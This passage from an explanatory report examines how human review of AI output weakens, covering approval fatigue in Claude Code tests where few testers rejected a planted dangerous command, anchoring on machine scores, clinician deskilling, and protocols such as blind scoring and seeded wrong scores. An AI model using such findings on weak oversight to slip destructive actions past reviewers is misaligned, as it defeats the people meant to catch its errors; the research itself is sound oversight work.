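Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

This interpretation is reasonable, so a fall in approvals doesn't prove a fall in oversight. But interruptions don't show how many mistakes users missed. They also come after the agent has begun to act, which may be soon enough to fix a badly written function but too late to save a deleted database.

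Later figures fit the idea that people save their attention for some decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. A user who has argued over the plan may feel less need to inspect every command. However, users often reject a plan only because they want something different, so the 39 per cent does not measure errors caught.

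Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97 per cent figure isn't proof of careless clicking either. A better test is to insert actions that users should reject.

#### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it.

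The testers did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers are unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise a dangerous command within a single session. Rare errors and growing trust could both explain the decline, because every earlier request had presumably been harmless.

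The experiment can also test how independent the human check was. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier, which blocked 937 and let 116 through. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any of the commands, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. The testers hadn't seen the classifier's verdict, so the most likely reason is that some commands looked harmless to both. Even without anchoring, a person who checks the same text as a machine may help least in the cases the machine gets wrong.

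Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers were not protecting their own code, and people might take more care when their own work is at risk. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. I think the catch rate of 13.6 per cent still shows that approval requests can be a very weak check, but the decline from 17 to 5 per cent is less certain.

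A decline within one session also doesn't establish a decline over months. Some reviewers may start each morning as alert as they were on their first day, while others may have stopped judging cases for themselves. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is good evidence that people want fewer interruptions, but it doesn't distinguish justified trust from fatigue. Either could also explain why the radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by its second year of use.

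### Losing the skill itself

Reviewers could also become worse at judging without the machine. This would be more serious than a lapse of attention, because hiding the machine's answer would not immediately restore their judgment. Researchers can test for this by having people judge cases without help before and after they have worked with a machine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on.

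The researchers looked at examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when the tool was off. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

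#### Other explanations for the Polish results

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, differences between patients and the season as possible explanations.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. They also suggest that the large falls at the centres with the highest starting rates could partly be regression to the mean.

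The results with the tool switched on make me more doubtful that lost skill is the whole explanation. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, above the 22.4 per cent without it but below the original 28.4 per cent. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, a useful tool should have brought the rate back to at least its old level. A change that affected every examination, such as different patients or a heavier workload, would explain this more easily. The doctors may also have begun to look less carefully even when the tool was on.

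These doctors also kept practising without AI. They did 648 examinations without it in the later period, only 18 per cent fewer than before. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose much skill from so small a drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the tool left doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. That would be a change in attention, which might disappear much faster than a loss of skill.

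#### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

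| | Before AI | AI available, switched off | AI switched on | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unaided detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted odds fell to 0.69 times their original level. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

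The results from the two countries could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors found more polyps with the AI on. Their unaided rate was also higher at the end than at the start, but mainly because the doctors with higher rates did more of the examinations in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp unaided had barely changed. By then the doctors had many months of extra practice, which might have hidden a loss of skill. Some did very few examinations in the last phase,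 one of them only 14.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it over three years at a single centre in Japan. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have offset some loss of skill.

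Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people who still do some of the work unaided are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill. They are much weaker evidence about people who never work unaided. Unlike the Polish doctors, a rater who sees the engine's score on every essay gets no unaided practice, and a newly hired rater may never have had much. GRE raters were less accurate after longer gaps between scoring days, so a rater's skill can apparently fade without practice even when no machine is involved. Raters in Texas don't see the engine's score, so they get unaided practice with every essay they read.

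## Which review protocols keep human judgment independent?

Many organisations show reviewers the machine's output to save time, so they don't want to hide it as Texas does. They can still protect reviewers' judgment by controlling when the machine's answer appears, who settles disagreements and what the reviewer has to judge. Blind samples, seeded responses and calibration tests mainly measure whether judgment has declined, and the organisation then has to act on the results.

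### Blind scoring throughout

A reviewer who never sees the machine's output cannot anchor on it when judging individual cases. The British studies of visible marks support this protocol, and breast cancer screening provides evidence on a much larger scale.

In English breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* uses data from 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, where arbitration settled every disagreement. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to agree if they could see that decision, and the case then skipped arbitration. When second readers worked blind, the odds of a recall were about 8 per cent lower, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled after blind readings, 22.1 per cent had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent after sighted readings.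 This was a cohort study, so other differences between the blind and sighted readings may explain part of the result.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier work in which blind readers recalled more women and found more cancers. Arbitration could explain why the results on recalls differ, because a blind reader's extra suspicion then leads to a recall only if the arbiter agrees. The paper also notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. A programme that wants blind review should therefore enforce it in software.

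Hiding an earlier mark adds little time if the reviewer was going to read the work properly anyway. Some of the examiners in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* expected visible marks to speed them up, but they worked at the same pace either way. The expense comes from adding a reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers and blind second readers found 82 more, or one for about every 1,200 extra readings. The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. No second readers in the study could see the first reader's decision, so it shows the value of a second opinion but not how much of that value came from hiding the first.

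#### When a blind re-mark did worse

The best evidence against blind review comes from England's exam regulator, Ofqual. Its *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared ways of reviewing marks that schools had challenged, using 32 examiners and papers from three exam boards. A sighted review, in which the examiner could see the original marks and comments, came closer to the estimated true score than a single blind re-mark. Two examiners who marked blind and then agreed on a mark came closest, putting about 5 to 6 per cent more papers within a few marks of that score than the sighted review did.

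The estimate of the true score was the average of the blind re-marks, which should have favoured blind re-marking if anything, so the result against it is hard to dismiss. But the single blind re-mark replaced the original mark, so it reflected only one examiner's opinion, whereas a sighted reviewer's mark combines two.

The table uses the anchoring model to show how much this matters. It assumes that each examiner's own errors are independent and have a variance of 1, and that a reviewer who sees the earlier mark moves two-thirds of the way towards it, as in the British studies.

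| Final mark | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One blind re-mark, original discarded | 1.00 |
| Sighted review | 0.56 |
| Average of two blind marks | 0.50 |

Ofqual found the same order. The original examiner's comments may also have helped the sighted reviewers. The lesson for a programme choosing a protocol is to keep both independent marks and combine them.

### Scoring first, then seeing the machine's score

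In one protocol, the reviewer enters a score, and the software saves it before showing the machine's score. The reviewer may then revise, and the software keeps both versions. This protects the first judgment from anchoring and still gives the reviewer a chance to notice a mistake.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible abnormalities in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

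| | AI visible from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged an abnormality | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |

*Only for abnormalities on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

The group that diagnosed first resisted the AI's mistakes slightly better but made slightly less use of its correct answers. If we take those figures at face value, diagnosing first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. But with so few participants, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The extra step added no measurable time, and both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

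The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was right 94 per cent of the time, so they would have done better if they had followed it more often. They also found it less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer may therefore protect independence partly by making people unwilling to reconsider.

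Some experts are more easily swayed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates made independently with those made with AI advice. On average, the experts moved about halfway to the AI's figure (a weight of 0.51), whether the move would make them more accurate or less. Under time pressure, the estimated influence of the advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

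The stored first score is therefore the most valuable part of this protocol. It remains independent of the machine's score even if the reviewer later changes their mind, and comparing it with the revised score directly estimates how much the machine influenced the reviewer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out another use. Researchers who know what a person would have answered alone can calculate the best result anyone could get by combining that answer with the AI's, then compare the person's actual decisions with that result.

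A reviewer who knows that the machine's score is coming might put less thought into their own first score. To discourage this, the organisation can lock that score and judge the reviewer's accuracy on it.

### Prompts and delays

Asking for an answer before showing advice is one example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, meaning a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with a 30-second wait and with advice that appeared only on request. The 199 online participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. These are the results when it was wrong:

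| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| The three forcing designs together | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so these results give no evidence that committing to an answer first works better than a short wait. Presumably, participants who committed first often gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 per cent without them, because the designs didn't improve results when the AI was right.

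These prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable, which may explain the mixed results.

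Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

A simpler measure is to make agreeing with the machine as much work as disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These people rejected fewer figures than the other half did, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. To help reviewers catch errors, an essay programme should have them enter a score every time instead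 of offering an "accept" button.

### A third reader who sees neither score

When an essay needs a third reading, the programme can hide both earlier scores, because a reader who sees them is likely to compromise. If the scores are 2 and 4, that reader may settle on 3, which leaves the average at 3, and the programme learns nothing from the reading it paid for. A blind reader who thinks the essay deserves a 4 raises the average to 3.33.

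There is little direct evidence for hiding the scores at this stage. Ofqual's best-performing method used two blind examiners, but they settled their differences by discussion. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, the principal examiner based the final mark on the two earlier ones, and the study didn't compare this with a blind third reading. The case for hiding the scores therefore rests mostly on how visible marks affect second readers.

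Sending disputed essays to a third reader adds relatively little work because the other essays need no extra reading. Mixing the disputed essays into that reader's ordinary work also hides the dispute. But a third reader can't help if the second has already followed the first, as seems to have happened in breast screening, because no dispute arises.

### Asking people to judge what the machine can't

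None of these protocols removes errors that raters and the engine share from the start. A programme can try to reduce these shared errors by having raters concentrate on reasoning and content.

In the 2013 GRE experiment, Attali and colleagues tested a rubric of this kind and found that reliability was lower on one task and higher on the other. The lower reliability isn't necessarily a failure, because raters may find it harder to agree about an argument than about grammar. The higher reliability doesn't show that the raters' errors became less like the engine's. To test that, a programme would need expert scores for essays the engine had overrated, so that it could check whether raters using the new rubric overrated them less. It would also have to pay for new sample essays and retraining.

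In the same experiment, an 18-point scale made scores significantly more reliable. Part of the gain may come from less rounding. Rounding to whole points adds about 1/12, or 0.083, to the error variance, while a scale that divides each point into three adds only 0.009. For a rater whose own error variance is 0.36, the finer scale would reduce the total from about 0.44 to 0.37.

A finer rating scale makes anchoring easier to measure, though it doesn't prevent it. If a machine's score pulls a rater from 3.0 to 3.3, the shift shows up on a scale of thirds but usually not on a whole-point scale.

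### A blind sample alongside visible review

An organisation that wants reviewers to see the machine's scores can still hide them on a random tenth of cases. If seeing the scores doesn't influence reviewers, they should differ from the machine by about the same amount whether or not the score is hidden.

For example, a rater's scores might differ from the engine's by an average of 0.60 points in the blind sample and 0.42 points elsewhere. The machine's estimated pull is then:

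w = 1 − 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.30

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 100 blind responses and 900 visible ones would usually be enough to detect a difference of this size. A rater who scores 100 responses a day would finish them in ten working days. Experts don't have to score anything, so the main burden is the extra time reviewers need when they can't see the machine's answer. The blind cases also give them some unaided practice.

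The cases in which reviewers see the machine's score need to be chosen at random. If reviewers choose when to look, they will probably look at it in the hard cases, and those cases won't be comparable with the blind ones. Even with random selection, the comparison doesn't show whether moving towards the machine's score made the reviewers' scores better or worse. It will also underestimate the machine's influence if reviewers have absorbed its standards over months of use, because they will apply those standards in the blind cases too.

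A supervisor's rereading is not an independent check if the supervisor can see the first score. Ofqual cites research by Billington in which senior examiners checked other examiners' work with the marks visible. This method seemed to overestimate those examiners' accuracy, compared with testing them on papers whose correct marks were known but hidden from them. For the same reason, ETS advises that it may be important to keep supervisors' second readings blind when a programme uses them in statistics that assume independent ratings.

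### Seeded responses

Seeding, which mixes already-scored responses into raters' work, is a common way to check their accuracy. ETS describes two hypothetical programmes, one that makes about every 20th response a seed for experienced raters who score daily, and another that makes every tenth a seed because its raters score only occasionally. According to the Center for Assessment, programmes use the results to decide whether to retrain raters, rescore their work or dismiss them. It is less certain whether such feedback corrects drift, because the Californian study meant to test feedback lost its control group.

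Ordinary seeds don't show whether raters are deferring to the engine. Suppose raters can see the engine's scores, and the engine matches the experts on 85 per cent of the seeds. A rater who copies the engine without reading anything will also match the experts on 85 per cent, well above the 70 per cent that the 2017 American programme required of new raters. Some seeds must carry a wrong machine score to expose that rater.

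#### Seeds with a wrong machine score

A good design randomly varies the machine score that raters see beside the same essay. Here are invented results for essays that experts gave a 3:

| Machine score shown | Average score from raters |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| 3 (correct) | 3.0 |
| 5 (too high) | 3.7 |
| 1 (too low) | 2.6 |

With the high score, raters moved 0.6 of the 1.9 points from 3.1 to 5 (w = 0.32). With the low score, they moved 0.5 of the 2.1 points from 3.1 to 1 (w = 0.24). Including errors in both directions matters because people may respond to them differently, as the Greek teachers did.

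The correct machine scores help show whether reviewers are too suspicious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good output. Beck and colleagues therefore measured both undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, and overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that they rejected. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who rejects every suggestion has an undercorrection rate of zero but an overcorrection rate of 100 per cent.

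The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck and colleagues modelled their planted errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. An essay programme that planted only absurd scores would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should include the errors its engine makes, such as high scores for memorised passages and polished but empty arguments.

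#### Ethical and practical limits

A planted score must never affect a real result. Programmes can ensure this by planting scores only on old responses whose scores are already final. A hospital shouldn't attach a false AI finding to a patient who is waiting for a diagnosis, but it could use past cases and keep them out of the live record.

Inventing a machine score also deceives the reviewer. A programme can reduce the deception by using essays from its blind samples that the engine scored wrongly. It should also tell reviewers that some of their work will be test cases, without identifying which. The warning may usefully make reviewers more careful, but the results then show how they work when they know they are being tested.

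Planting errors also means that reviewers see errors more often. Suppose the engine is wrong on one response in 200, and one in 100 is a seed with a wrong score. Reviewers then see two planted errors for every real one, or three times as many errors as before. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so seeding may improve checking. But the catch rate will probably fall if the programme stops seeding, so the programme shouldn't use the seeded rate to predict how reviewers would do without seeds.

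Good seeds are also easier to score than ordinary essays. In ETS's example, supervisors review any seed on which fewer than 60 per cent of raters match the experts, and may drop it if its correct score is unclear. Dropping such seeds is fair to raters, but it removes some of the borderline essays on which they might be most tempted to rely on the engine.

#### How many seeds it takes

Small samples can make a steady rater look as if they are getting worse, or hide a real decline. Suppose a programme wants to detect a fall in exact agreement with the experts from 90 to 80 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall of that size. The number of seeds needed in each period is:

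n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 200

The 0.85 is the average of the two agreement rates, the 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the desired chance of detection. Detecting a smaller change takes many more seeds, about 690 in each period for a fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

A rater who scores 100 responses a day, 5 per cent of them seeds, needs 40 working days to score 200 seeds, and a before-and-after comparison requires two such periods, or 400 seeds. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* analysed the 2017 programme, in which raters scored an average of 485 seeds each. That is enough for only one comparison per person.

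Seeds that carry a wrong machine score take even longer to accumulate. If one seed in five carries a wrong score, these seeds make up 1 per cent of the work, and collecting 200 of them takes 20,000 responses per period. A programme can realistically monitor individuals only for a collapse, such as a fall from 70 to 30 per cent in the share of planted errors they catch. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 24 of these seeds in each period, or 2,400 responses.

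Testing many individuals also produces false alarms. With 100 raters and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, each round of tests will flag about five people whose accuracy hasn't changed, half of them for an apparent improvement. Someone should therefore reread a flagged rater's work blind before anyone retrains or dismisses that rater.

Groups are much easier to monitor. Twenty raters who each score ten seeds produce 200 scores in two days. But these scores are less informative if everyone gets the same ten essays, because one difficult essay will trip up many raters at once. In the 2017 data, differences between responses accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy. If the same share applied here, and the programme used ten different essays in the next period, the 200 scores would be worth only about 39 independent ones:

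200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.22) ≈ 39

A programme should therefore spread many different seeds across its raters. Group averages can also hide a serious decline in a few raters. If two of the 20 raters fall from 90 to 40 per cent and the others stay at 90, the average falls only to 85 per cent. Group figures are best for judging a protocol or a new engine, and individual figures for choosing whose work to reread.

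### Calibration tests

Calibration tests before live scoring address raters' fading knowledge of the rubric. ETS also describes them as a way to make raters' decisions consistent with one another again.

Programmes may not need to test raters before every shift. Wendler and colleagues had 46 experienced GRE raters score up to 630 essays each, and varied how often the raters calibrated. Calibrating on the first day seemed to affect scoring for at least three scoring days, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, the essays may not have had the same mix of scores as live work, and the results may depend on the type of essay question. The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts in raters who have been away for a month.

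Short tests are poor at identifying weak raters. The 2017 programme gave trainees two sets of ten responses and required them to match the experts on at least seven responses in at least one set. A trainee whose true accuracy was 60 per cent had about a 62 per cent chance of passing, ignoring a further rule that failed anyone who gave a score two points away from the experts'. Raters who did better on the qualifying sets were still more accurate in live scoring.

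Calibration tests don't measure deference if raters take them without seeing a machine score. A rater can pass one and still copy the machine's scores during regular work. Combining these tests with planted wrong machine scores can help identify the cause of a problem. If a rater still does well on blind calibration tests but misses more of the planted errors, deference or inattention is more likely than lost skill. If both results get worse, the rater may no longer be applying the rubric correctly and may need retraining.

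### Combining scores after the human has finished

In blind review, software can combine the human and machine scores after the rater submits theirs. This addresses the main objection to blind review, that it gives up the accuracy raters can gain from seeing a good machine's score. Combining independent scores is older than computer scoring. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study by Wiseman that combined four examiners' independent scores for each essay by children taking the 11-plus, an English school-entrance exam.

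Blind scores also let a programme choose the right weights. If the human and machine errors are independent and average zero, the best weight for the machine is:

V_R ÷ (V_R + V_M)

The programme can estimate the error variances of the rater (V_R) and the machine (V_M) from seeded responses. If they are 0.50 and 0.25, the machine should get two-thirds of the weight, and the combined score has an error variance of 0.17. If the rater instead sees the machine's score and moves halfway towards it, the resulting score has an error variance of 0.19. The difference is small, so a programme that cares only about average accuracy could reasonably accept some anchoring. But combining the scores afterwards also keeps an independent human score for monitoring and retraining the machine, and it avoids shrinking the gaps that the discrepancy threshold is meant to catch.

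The programme shouldn't ignore small differences when it combines scores. Ofqual tested a rule that kept the original mark whenever the reviewer's mark was within a set tolerance, such as three marks, and found that this introduced error. The programme also shouldn't average scores that are far apart. If a rater gives 1 to an essay that never addresses the question and the engine gives it 5, the essay should go to a third reader who sees neither score, rather than receive a 3. Disagreements over yes-or-no decisions should also go to a third reader, because there may be nothing to average.

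The table compares the protocols. "Protects" means a protocol helps keep judgment independent, and "measures" means it can only show a loss of independence.

| Protocol | Failure it addresses | Role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring throughout | Anchoring | Protects | Strong that it reduces the pull of earlier scores; mixed on accuracy when a blind score replaces the first |
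| Scoring first, with both versions logged | Anchoring and loss of the reviewer's own answer | Protects the first score and measures the pull on the second | Moderate for independence; weak for better final decisions |
| Waits and advice on request | Quick acceptance of advice | Partly protects | Mixed |
| Blind third reader | Compromise between visible scores | Protects | Mostly indirect |
| Rubric aimed at reasoning and content | Errors that people and the engine share | May protect | Mixed for reliability; untested for shared errors |
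| Finer scale | Rounding and hidden small shifts | Helps measurement | Good for reliability; none for independence |
| Blind random sample | Unnoticed anchoring | Measures | Sound in principle; few published results from visible review |
| Ordinary seeded responses | Inaccuracy and drift | Measures accuracy only | Strong, with long use in live scoring |
| Seeds with a wrong machine score | Deference | Measures | Good in experiments; little from live essay scoring |
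| Calibration tests | Fading knowledge of the rubric | Measures skill and refreshes it | Moderate; the effect lasts at least three scoring days |

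## Do the findings apply to people who review other AI outputs?

An essay programme can hide the machine's score because the rater still has an essay to read. Labelling, grading and diagnosis are similar, since the machine gives an answer about material that already exists and a person can answer first. When a machine writes a report, drafts code or chooses a command, the reviewer usually starts from what the machine produced. If an organisation hid a report written by a language model, for example, the reviewer would have nothing to read.

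Most review jobs share the conditions that make essay scoring hard to check. Reviewers handle large volumes, nobody has an answer key, and the machine is right so often that approving everything looks sensible. But other work can differ from essay scoring in ways that affect how well human review works.

One difference is that an essay score is a single number, while a report might contain 40 factual claims, two of them wrong. A reviewer with a 70 per cent chance of catching each error will catch both only 49 per cent of the time. A click on "approve" also doesn't show which claims the reviewer checked. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications that lets organisations split a response into separate claims for reviewers to label. This makes the job more like essay scoring.

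Language models can also produce arguments for their answers, whereas a scoring engine usually gives only a number. The tutors who saw an AI's written reasoning accepted more of its wrong labels. The British examiners whose marks moved two-thirds of the way to a colleague's could also see comments.

Reviewers may also lack the skill to do the task themselves, whereas essay raters have to pass a test on the job they will be checking. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people without special training checked emissions figures. Only 21 per cent accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical accounting distinction. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, perhaps because they were already trying, although the bonus was only £0.75.

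Finally, a programme can correct an essay score before it releases the results, or afterwards on appeal, but nobody can take back a sent email or easily restore a deleted database.

### How far a suggested label moves people

Companies and researchers pay people to label text, images and video, then use the labels to train or test AI models. Many now show the labellers a language model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested how these suggestions affect the labellers when the right label is partly a matter of opinion (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025).

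The experiment used excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccines and local support during the pandemic. Labellers marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family, appeared in each excerpt. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions as they labelled. The experiment had 410 participants, including those in a smaller replication with conversations from Boston. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the human group also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

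| Labellers who had to agree | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover suggestions shown as plain text, as text disclosing that they came from AI, and as labels already highlighted on the screen. Unanimous agreement was most common with highlighting.

Majority voting can make a suggestion's moderate influence on each person look much larger. If each of five labellers has a 45 per cent chance of applying a label without seeing it suggested, a majority will apply it about 41 per cent of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 68 per cent, a majority will apply it about 81 per cent of the time. Real labels vary in how obvious they are, so these are not estimates from the experiment. But they show why a vote among people who have all seen the same suggestion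 does little to protect against its influence.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the shift. Labellers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though they probably spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Suggestions didn't significantly change how often people failed simple tests of understanding, and those who saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

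Some of the movement may have been an improvement. With 20 themes, people easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, found that a language model sometimes identified examples that people had missed. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which hints that the speaker is vegetarian. Labellers saw the model's answer only after giving their own, which preserved their independent judgment while still showing what the model added.

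Schroeder and colleagues had no outside standard for telling whether GPT-4's suggestions gave groups useful reminders or led them to defer to the model. Either way, the suggestions changed the results substantially. Unaided groups found that people had based their vaccine decisions on data in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, while groups that saw the suggestions as text found this in 19.

The participants were online workers, and experts might hold to their own views more firmly. Beck and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. Participants who were sceptical of AI a week before the task caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism was not enough for the Greek teachers, whose average attitude to AI grading was negative, so an organisation shouldn't rely on hiring sceptics.

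### Testing a model on labels it suggested

Developers often measure a model by comparing its answers with human labels. If the labelers saw the model's suggestions as they worked, developers are partly comparing the model with itself.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

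| Model tested | Against unaided human labels | Against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Neither model had changed. A developer who looked only at the right-hand column would think both models matched human judgment well, and could decide, based on labels that were no longer independent, to stop using human labellers.

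Assisted labels would probably inflate other models' scores too. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against labels from unaided people. The models evidently agreed on some labels that most people would not have applied, so a developer can't solve the problem just by using one model for suggestions and testing another.

Project Kaleidoscope has a similar weakness. Its reviewers see labels from a first-pass AI judge while they build the reference set used to decide which AI judges are good enough. To reduce automation bias, reviewers must choose a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the judge's. That is better than an "accept" button, but Schroeder's labellers also had to choose their own labels when suggestions appeared as text. By majority vote, they still applied more than 80 per cent of the suggestions. The reference set would be a stronger test if reviewers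 labelled at least part of it without seeing the judge's labels.

Training on assisted labels should preserve the model's mistakes, just as retraining an essay engine on anchored human scores would. Schroeder and colleagues measured only the effect on evaluation, so the size of the effect on training is still uncertain for tasks like theirs.

A video platform uses a process similar to essay routing and adjudication. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a content-labelling system in live use that accepts a model's label when the model is highly confident. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and if the two disagree, a second person labels it and the majority label is used. The developers decided against adding more models because a second or third usually gave the same label as the first. The same problem arose when three models marked university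 essays.

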